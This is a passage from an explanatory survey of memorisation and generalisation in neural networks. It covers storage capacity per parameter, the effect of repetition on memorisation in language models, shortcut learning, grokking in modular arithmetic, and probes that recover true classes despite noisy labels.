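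Part of the variation comes from the amount of training. Allen-Zhu and Li, cited by Basareh and colleagues, measured 1 bit per parameter after 100 presentations of each fact and 2 bits after 1,000. But Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 presentations and measured no more than 2.2 bits, so more repetition alone probably wouldn't raise the figure to 3.6.

The studies also count stored bits differently. Nguyen and colleagues count all 100 bits of a sequence once the network predicts 90% of them correctly, although recording a sequence with that many errors takes only about 53 bits. The adapter study counts only strings that the model encodes in fewer than 704 bits, so it misses partial learning. We can therefore rely on the rough size of these figures, a few bits per parameter at most, but not on any exact value.

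Basareh and colleagues also report that the number of facts a network can store grows exponentially with its width. This seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter, but their networks had a separate list of parameters for every entity, so adding facts also added parameters. In the largest experiment, these lists contained 99% of the parameters. When all parameters were counted, capacity levelled off at about 2.2 bits per parameter.

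### When the data exceed the capacity

Ordinary text contains general patterns as well as detail. To separate them, Morris and colleagues compared a model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits = (bits to encode the text with the reference model) − (bits to encode it with whichever of the two models does better)

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the passage takes no more bits with the reference model than with the trained one, the count of memorised bits is zero.

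As the training text grew, models memorised more until they reached their capacity. With still more text, memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. Some of this fall may come from the measure, because a small model trained on a lot of text often predicts a passage less well than a larger reference model. But test loss also showed double descent, starting roughly when the data exceeded the models' capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can't store every example separately has to use the same information for several examples.

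As a training set grows, a model with limited capacity can save more space by learning shared structure than by memorising details. Suppose every letter in a collection contains a different ten-digit phone number, which takes 33 bits to store. The letters share a layout, which takes 500 bits to learn and saves 5 bits per letter. A model with room for 1,000 bits can store all the numbers from 30 letters, and learning the layout would save only 150 bits. With 1,000 letters, the numbers would need 33,000 bits. Using 500 bits to store numbers would then save 500 bits, while using them to learn the layout would save 5,000.

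Gradient descent often finds shared patterns first, even when a network has room to memorise everything, as the experiments with partly wrong labels showed. Limited capacity is therefore not the only reason models learn patterns, but it does stop a model from going on to store all the details.

### Why repeated text is stored more readily

Large language models train on far more text than they can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Commercial models such as Llama 3 train on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly 0.002 bits per token. A model can memorise only a tiny fraction of its training text word for word. How often a passage is repeated in the training data strongly affects whether the model memorises it.

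Generative models are more likely to copy a passage that is repeated in their training data. Each copy pushes the parameters in much the same direction, so the changes add up, as they do for a feature that many images share, such as whiskers in photographs of cats. Repetition also makes a passage worth storing. Storing a 1,000-bit passage saves nothing if it appears once, but saves 99,000 bits if it appears 100 times.

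In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the most common of the 100,000 sequences came up about 4 million times during the longest training runs, and the rarest about 40 times. The networks stored the common sequences first, but they became better at memorising as they trained. A sequence ten times as rare needed only about a fifth as many presentations, so the 12-layer networks stored it about twice as late instead of ten times as late.

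To check this, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest single-layer network, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences after one presentation. The sequences were random, so better knowledge of language can't explain the faster learning. The networks also forgot most of the first set while learning the second.

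Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested how repetition affects memorisation in language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They inserted book passages, fictional biographies and test questions into the training text, and randomly chose whether each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The random choice matters because passages that are often repeated in ordinary text may also be simpler or more famous, which could itself make them easier to memorise.

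Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the total amount of text. Models memorised a passage better if it appeared in 100 billion tokens than if it appeared equally often in 500 billion. When a passage appeared only early in training, the model could forget it by the end. Both results suggest that other text gradually overwrites a stored passage unless the passage reappears. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

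Repeated text also complicates the definition of memorisation. If we remove one of 256 copies of a passage and retrain the model, it will probably still recite the passage, so Feldman's score for that copy would be close to zero. To detect the memorisation, we have to leave out every copy, as Wei and colleagues did for the passages they inserted 0 times.

### Why facts need more room than rules

A short procedure can replace a table of the million sums of two numbers below 1,000. No procedure gives the founding years of a million organisations, so a model has to store them one by one, like the facts in the Rules-and-Facts model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year known to lie between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. A million of them would need about 9 million bits, or 4.5 million parameters if each parameter stores 2 bits.

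Basareh and colleagues tested whether networks use rules to save space. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, so if A was a sibling of B, B was a sibling of A. In another, a third of the facts followed from the others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". When these datasets had at least 360 facts, networks could store them with a smaller width than they needed for random facts.

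This worked only with carefully tuned training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks needed the same width for all three kinds of data, probably because they stored the predictable facts one by one instead of learning a rule that would have saved space.

Li tested published models on 1,400 questions about facts that range from famous to very obscure. Among 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by a similar amount (R² = 0.91). Models of the same size scored only about 1.6 percentage points higher for each year later they were released, which is not clearly different from zero. The gain would have been about 15 points a year if factual knowledge had improved as quickly as one estimate suggests general capability per parameter did.

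Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which created some of the relationship with size. Larger models also tend to train on more text, so storage may not be the only reason they know more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Their accuracy correlated more closely with the total number of parameters (R² = 0.67) than with the number in use at a time (0.41), as we would expect if storage limits what they know.

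## Why do misleading patterns pass for structure?

A model with limited capacity saves the most space by storing patterns that recur in its training data, and most ways of separating structure from detail also treat recurrence as a sign that a pattern is worth learning. Spurious features, such as the water behind ducks in photographs, recur too, so they can pass for structure. Researchers call relying on these features shortcut learning. They call the feature the network should have used, such as the bird's shape, the core feature.

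### A rule that is right 95% of the time

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying this problem. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, with 95% of the training birds matching their background. A simplified version could have 1,000 training photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. One rule for telling them apart uses only the background. Another uses only the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background.

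| Rule | Accuracy when 95% of birds match | Accuracy when half match | Bits to record the 1,000 training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 286 |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 469 |

Without a rule, the labels would take 1,000 bits, so the background compresses them better than the shape does. The matched birds also have low memorisation scores. Test data from the same source can't reveal the problem, because the background is the better predictor there too.

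Even a model that knew both rules would be most accurate on this source if it followed the background. If the two rules' errors are independent, they disagree on 14% of photographs from this source, and the background is right in 68% of those cases. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data from the same source.

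Researchers expose the shortcut by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of label and background. The lowest result is called the worst-group accuracy. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that an ordinary network averaged 98.1% on Waterbirds, with groups weighted as in the training data, but only 74.9% on its worst group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land, so with this weighting, getting a quarter of such birds wrong adds only 0.3 points to the average error.

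### A preference for simple features

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a better one is available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with an automobile and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They trained four standard convolutional networks, then swapped parts between test images. Swapping the photographs had no effect on the predictions, while swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of these architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

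The digit was at least as reliable as the photograph, so using it did not reduce accuracy on data from the same source. In another experiment, by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was less reliable than the more complex ones. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. One feature needed a single straight boundary but could give only 95% accuracy, while several others needed more pieces and could give 100%. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on new data and fell to 50% when the simple feature was scrambled. When that feature was removed from training, they reached 100%. Neither combining several networks nor training on inputs altered to fool the network solved the problem.

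Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this evidence comes from partly artificial data, because there is no general definition of a feature. Theory gives some support in simple models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for learning the spurious feature first:

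strength of spurious feature × (2α − 1) > strength of core feature

α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 95%, the background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird's shape. The factor 2α − 1 arises in the same way as the push on the whisker weight in the cat model. Out of 100 birds, 95 push the background weight one way and five push it back, for a net push of 90.

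### Why larger models can do worse

After learning to rely on the background, a large network can memorise the exceptions instead of learning to use the bird's shape. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested models of different sizes on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images showed blond men. They gave examples from small groups more weight so that every group counted equally in training.

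| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

Average error fell as the models grew, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. Worst-group error was high at every model size without the extra weight on small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues think this happens because large models tend to fit the data while memorising as few examples as possible. In the simplified dataset, a network has to memorise 50 exceptions if it uses the background and 100 if it uses the shape. Giving the 50 mismatched birds extra weight doesn't change these counts. Once the network has memorised them, their loss is close to zero and stays there even when multiplied by 19.

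Discarding data does change the number of exceptions. If we keep the 50 mismatched birds and only 50 of the matched ones, the background has 50 exceptions out of 100 and the shape has about ten. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on a balanced subset of this kind, with less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. In simulations, larger models did worse on the smallest groups only if the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better.

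### When memorised exceptions do the damage

In the simplified dataset, the shape sometimes indicated the wrong label. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied inputs that each have a core feature, a stronger spurious feature, and many random numbers that differ between examples. Here the core feature is reliable, so a model could fit all the data without memorising anything. In their illustration, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples.

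Without the random numbers, a linear model first learns the spurious feature. The exceptions still have a large loss, so further training shifts the model towards the core feature, and it eventually classifies new examples of both kinds correctly. With the random numbers, the model can fit the exceptions individually. The loss then approaches zero while the model still relies on the spurious feature, so further training does little to shift it towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues proved that in the limit of a large dataset, under conditions on the strength and number of the features, such a model predicts the spurious attribute for every new example.

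A network that recognises a waterbird on land by a scratch on the lens learns nothing useful about other waterbirds on land. In Feldman's long-tail argument, by contrast, memorising one penguin helps with the next. The effect of memorisation also depends on how strong the details unique to each example are. In a regression example, faint details let the model absorb label noise harmlessly, but when they were ten times as strong, the model learned the true curve only partly.

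Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds and found higher scores for birds on the wrong background. High scores therefore mark the exceptions to the misleading pattern without revealing the pattern itself. Someone who cleaned the dataset by removing the highest-scoring examples would remove the best evidence that the background is an unreliable guide to the type of bird.

Memorisation-aware training (MAT) uses the exceptions to a misleading pattern to guide training. Two networks each train on half the data and predict the labels of the other half, so neither can have memorised the examples it predicts. MAT then calibrates the predicted probabilities and adds their logarithms to a new network's scores as it trains. Suppose the calibrated probability of "waterbird" is 90% for a waterbird on water and 10% for a waterbird on land. Before the new network has learned anything,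 its loss is 0.11 on the first bird and 2.30 on the second. The added term already accounts for the background, so the network can lower its loss mainly by learning something else, such as the bird's shape.

The table shows worst-group accuracy when neither training nor model selection used group labels.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 66.4% | 88.1% |
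| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Words such as "no" and "never" | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of an identity group | 67.2% | 68.1% |

The gains are large on the two image datasets and small on CivilComments. An earlier method that inferred the groups from the same kind of held-out mistakes also reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and did better on CivilComments, at 72.2%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions rather than MAT's loss.

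### Retraining only the last layer

A network can give the wrong answer even though its representation contains the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they put the same birds on a plain grey background. The network was pre-trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of its ability to recognise birds. But in experiments without such pre-training, linear probes also recovered core features from networks that got every exception wrong.

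This suggests a repair that takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the representation and trained a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by between one and five points, as expected when a classifier stops using a feature that usually predicts the label.

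The repair fails if the representation has not kept the core feature. On Shah and colleagues' combined digits and photographs, probes recovered the photograph poorly when the digit always matched the label, but with high accuracy when the digit matched it in 99% of cases.

Noise in the core feature also weakens the repair. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network and found that the lowest training loss gives the core feature a share of

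α = (spurious noise) / (core noise + spurious noise)

where noise means variance. If the core feature is four times as noisy, its share is 0.2. Restoring it to full strength would mean multiplying the output by five, which also amplifies the noise from the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining fell from 95.0% to 87.6% as Ye and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels from zero to 10%. (They divided the test birds only by background, so these figures aren't comparable with Kirichenko's.) At 10%, the representation was 5.5 points worse than before the network had trained on Waterbirds at all. Freezing some of the original features before training raised accuracy to 92.4%.

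Some units respond to both the real feature and the misleading one, and retraining the last layer cannot separate the two. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases, but no malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Some of the units kept after retraining responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The evidence for this last finding comes from maps of the image regions that activate each unit, and such maps can be inaccurate.

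Finally, the held-out set needs a better balance of groups than the training set. Some researchers had reported gains without this, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found little or no improvement when both sets had the same balance. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to held-out examples that the network got wrong.

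### Models trained on billions of images

Training on more varied data might make shortcuts less reliable and so less useful. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public CLIP-style models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images by comparing them with descriptions of each class, without further training. One of the tests, UrbanCars, shows city or country cars with two spurious features: a city or country background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

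| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better on ImageNet but no better on the worst group of UrbanCars. When only the size of the image network changed, a larger one lowered UrbanCars accuracy by 4.2 points on average, although it helped about as often as it hurt. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the worst UrbanCars group.

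The choice of training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages cover different architectures, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but models trained on filtered and larger collections also did better when architectures were matched.

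These tests check for shortcuts that someone already suspected. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most detection methods search for groups on which a model does badly at a given task, so they can't be used without one. It proposes a way to find and name unexpected associations that doesn't require a task.

### What information does a remedy need?

Inputs and labels alone can't show which feature is spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *ZIN* with two datasets of coloured digits, each combining two environments (sources with different conditions).

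| | Shape predicts the label | Colour predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A (shape is the core feature) | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Dataset B (colour is the core feature) | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

If we mix equal amounts of data from the two environments, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both datasets. Each combination of shape, colour and label is as common in A as in B, so no algorithm that receives only the mixture can tell them apart. Lin and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity arises much more generally.

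In the new test data, the spurious feature was right only 10% of the time. EIIL, which infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinary model, scored 67.2% on dataset A and 17.8% on dataset B. Ordinary training showed the reverse pattern, scoring 14.5% on A and 80.1% on B. A method that was told which environment each example came from, and looked for a feature with the same relationship to the label in both environments, scored 66.4% on A and 84.7% on B.

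Environment labels help only if the spurious feature behaves differently across environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that without such differences, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the core feature. In one of their models, halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed, so two very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. They also constructed cases where an exhaustive search would find the core feature but no fast algorithm could, assuming that a related search problem is hard.

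Other remedies need other information.

| Remedy | Information beyond inputs and labels |
|---|---|
| Balancing groups or retraining the last layer | Group labels for at least some examples |
| Looking for stable features | Several environments in which the spurious feature behaves differently |
| Choosing views, such as birds on new backgrounds | Knowledge of which features should not matter |
| MAT and other methods based on mistakes | An assumption that mistakes mark exceptions to a spurious feature |

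The methods in the last row come closest to working without extra information. They can work well, as MAT's results show, but only if their assumption is true. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) also concludes that methods which infer groups from the data need further assumptions to find the core feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) proposes a remedy that changes only the step size, and it studies cases where the core feature predicts every training label and the spurious feature does not. That assumption fails in Dataset B and when labels are wrong.

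Ye and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect Just Train Twice, which trains one network, then trains another with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining was 78.6%, nine points below ordinary training followed by the same retraining. Many of the examples given extra weight were probably mislabelled. An example that a network gets wrong may be a waterbird on land, a mislabelled image or a lone penguin, and giving it more weight helps only if its label is right.

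## Can rules and memorised examples be separated inside a trained network?

Methods such as Just Train Twice use only a network's mistakes, but the weights may contain more information. If a network computes a general rule in one part and stores individual examples in another, we could keep the first part and remove the second. Arithmetic is a convenient test case, because researchers know the rule exactly and can recognise it inside the network.

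### Fitting the examples first, finding the rule later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables, such as the table of all sums modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its order or size. The networks trained on some of the entries and had to predict the rest.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other entries barely rose until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. The loss on those entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so early stopping would have ended the run long before the network found the rule.

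This delay, known as grokking, is longest when the data are barely sufficient. For one operation, when the networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training accuracy and held-out accuracy rose almost together. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted time, even with 95% of the table, although the formula is short.

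### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and analysed its weights.

The network treats addition as rotation. It places each number at an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. It does this at several frequencies k, which determine how far the angle turns from one number to the next. The number a has the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by a sine and a cosine. It combines these for a and b using identities such as

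cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The last layer then gives each possible answer c a score. Apart from a weight for each frequency, this is

score(c) = sum over k of cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A smaller example is 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the last, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The table shows the scores.

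| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers, one frequency would not be enough in practice, because two wrong answers would score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones, since an answer that nearly matches at one frequency usually matches badly at another. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies. Removing any of the five from its output greatly increased the loss, and removing everything else reduced it.

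Nanda and colleagues then went back over the training run. They measured the training loss without the five frequencies to see how much the network relied on memorised answers, and the loss with only those frequencies to see how far the rule had developed.

| Epochs | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
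| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The rule therefore developed gradually over thousands of epochs while the network still did badly on new sums. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. During the middle phase, the network contained both the rule and the memorised answers, and someone who knew the five frequencies could have separated them.

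### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network might change its method after reaching perfect training accuracy. Its loss can still fall if it gives the right answers higher scores. Larger weights raise the scores, but weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours the more efficient method, meaning the one that produces high scores with smaller weights. Grokking happens if the rule is more efficient than memorising but takes longer to learn.

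Memorising another sum requires more weight, whereas the rule covers it without any more. Memorising should therefore be more efficient up to some critical dataset size, beyond which the rule should be. The argument resembles the one about letters and phone numbers in a model of limited capacity, with weight in place of bits.

Varma and colleagues first checked the premise by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that used the rule. As the dataset grew, only the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores.

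They also predicted that grokking could be reversed. They trained networks on the whole table until they answered every sum correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, although the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. The threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, with datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, apparently because the two methods were about equally efficient.

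The successful predictions are good evidence for the theory, but it is incomplete. Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, although the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself can have an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also do not explain why the rule takes longer to learn.

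Other research suggests that the delay depends on the training set-up as well as the task. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, relate it to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks, and induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding inputs with spurious information.

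More recent studies have mostly examined how general the Fourier mechanism is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers found different mechanisms when they changed the architecture or training settings, and looks for one algorithm behind them all. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that does addition with images. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests whether a network can skip the memorisation phase if its architecture leaves less room for solutions other than the Fourier one. Designing such an architecture requires knowing what kind of rule to expect.

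### A rule hidden behind wrong answers

A network can drop its memorised answers after grokking because the rule gives the same answers. If some training labels are wrong, the network has to keep both the rule and the exceptions to fit them all. Liu and Lu looked for both in their two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113. The training set contained half of all the sums, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the 6,380 training sums had correct answers.

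Each hidden unit in these networks has three lists of weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. Liu and Lu split each list into waves of different frequencies. They found the strongest frequency in each unit's answer list, kept only that frequency in all three of the unit's lists, and put the other frequencies into a second network.

Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the network made from the strongest waves got almost all new sums right. The network made from the remainder still fitted many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new sums. So the original network had learned the rule, but its memorised answers hid it.

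In a second test, Liu and Lu kept all the frequencies but, after training, replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that squares its input. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, while the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers it had memorised. Unlike the rule, the memorised answers seem to depend on the exact function used in training.

They also tried a simpler version on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its last layer. Accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. The transformer reproduced 98.1% of the correct training answers but only 36.8% of the wrong ones, down from 100%. This separation is much less complete, but it shows that the approach is not limited to two-layer networks.

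Filtering by frequency depends on already knowing that waves are a good way to represent modular addition, and for most tasks we don't know the equivalent. Liu and Lu therefore tried to separate the rule from the exceptions by selecting whole units. They ranked the units by how much each could contribute to the output, which requires no knowledge of the task, and kept however many gave the best accuracy on a validation set.

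This improved accuracy on new sums, mainly when few answers were wrong, but much less than filtering did. Filtering the chosen units afterwards still gave lower accuracy than filtering alone, so some of the rule must have been in the discarded units. Ranking units by how wave-like their weights were gave similar results. The validation set contained about 2,550 correct sums, twice as many as the training set did at 80% noise, so even this small improvement relied on clean data that might not be available in practice.

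### Probes that do better than the network

No one can write down the rule for recognising a shirt, so image classifiers have to be tested differently. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained classifiers on partly random labels until the networks fitted nearly all the labels, then tested whether the hidden layers still distinguished the true classes.

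For each recorded label, their probe collects a layer's outputs for all training images with that label and finds the main directions in which these outputs vary. For a new image, it chooses the label whose directions make the smallest angle with the layer's output. The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, so it has no extra information about the true classes.

The table shows accuracy on test images with true labels. "20% random" means each training label had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, which could be the same as the original. The probe's figures are for its best layer.

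| Network and images | Network, 20% random | Probe, 20% random | Network, 80% random | Probe, 80% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87.4% | 96.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.7% | 83.6% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 67.1% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 38.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

The probe did better in every case except ResNet-18 with 20% random labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy mostly report relative gains, which can be misleading. For example, the probe's 45% improvement for AlexNet at the higher noise level is a rise from 3.4% to 5.0%. They also chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly favours the probe.

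The probe can succeed with so many random labels because the errors are spread evenly. With ten classes and 80% random labels, about 28% of the images labelled "shirt" are shirts, and each other class makes up about 8%. A summary of the whole group will therefore still reflect shirts more than any other class, whereas the network had to fit each label separately. The probe's advantage would shrink if the errors followed a pattern, as human labelling mistakes often do.

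### Does the probe find the classes or add them?

Ketha and Ramaswamy also built probes with the true labels. Even when the network had trained on completely random labels and its output was no better than guessing, these probes reached 95% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST. The network had never received any information about which images belonged together, so the classes must have come from the probe's labels, and the network supplied only a representation in which images of the same class were similar enough for the probe to use.

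A reverse experiment shows how much a probe can add to what a network has learned. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on true labels and then built probes with randomly changed ones. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 with 80% random labels, the probe matched almost five times as many of the changed training labels as the network's own output did. AlexNet had never seen those labels, so it could not have memorised them. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and some AlexNet layers output 4,096 numbers, so the probe can probably fit each image separately.

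The probes built with corrupted labels are better evidence about the network, but they also need to be compared with probes on an untrained network. Images of the same digit look alike, and random weights preserve much of that similarity. Probes on untrained networks often did better than the trained networks' own outputs. In most cases, probes on trained networks did better still, so training on corrupted labels had usually improved the representation.

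The result for MNIST with 80% random labels is an exception in the table, because the same kind of probe scored higher on an untrained network than the 83.4% it reached on the trained one. The follow-up study, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, lists three similar exceptions, all with at least 60% random labels. With a linear probe instead, only one remained. How much a network seems to have learned can therefore depend on the probe.

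The linear probe uses a single direction for each label, so its directions can replace the weights of the network's last layer. Replacing them is a more direct test, because it changes the network's own predictions without further training. Accuracy on new images rose for most networks. ResNet-18 was again an exception, because its later layers contained no more usable information than its output did. The edited networks no longer fitted the corrupted training labels. In most of the cases shown, the proportion of training labels they matched was about the same as the proportion that were still correct, which suggests that the edit had largely removed the memorised errors.

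The follow-up also tracked the probes during training. Their accuracy mostly rose with the network's and peaked at about the same time, but then fell less as the network memorised the wrong labels. When the researchers replaced the last layer at epoch 40 and continued training on the corrupted labels, much of the improvement often disappeared.

Early stopping can achieve the same thing more simply. On MNIST with 80% random labels, a network stopped at its best point was over 90% accurate, compared with 83.4% for the first probe. On CIFAR-100, however, the probe did better than early stopping when less than 60% of the labels were random.

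Ketha and Ramaswamy also used the first probe to correct the training labels, then trained the network further on the relabelled set. This worked well for some networks and badly for others. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet with 20% random labels, the probe corrected 6% of the wrong labels but made 24% of the right ones wrong, which almost doubled the number of wrong labels.

### Confining or removing memorised examples

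If a trained network mixes rules and examples in the same units, it may be easier to keep them apart during training. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that image classifiers memorised examples in a small number of units scattered over many layers. They then trained networks in which some units were active for every image and each image also had a few private units, much like the private weights in the cat model. Switching off the private units after training reduced accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. If Feldman is right about rare examples, switching off all the private units could still harm predictions on rare kinds of image.

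Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Memorization Sinks*. They found that when a model memorises a repeated passage of natural text, the passage becomes entangled with the model's general language ability, so removing it afterwards damages that ability too. Their method gives each passage its own set of units, which are active whenever the passage recurs. Other text can overwrite traces of the passage in the shared units, but not in this set. In models with around a billion parameters, they could then switch off a passage's units with little loss of general ability. The method has to identify repeated passages during training, so it cannot help with a model that has already been trained.

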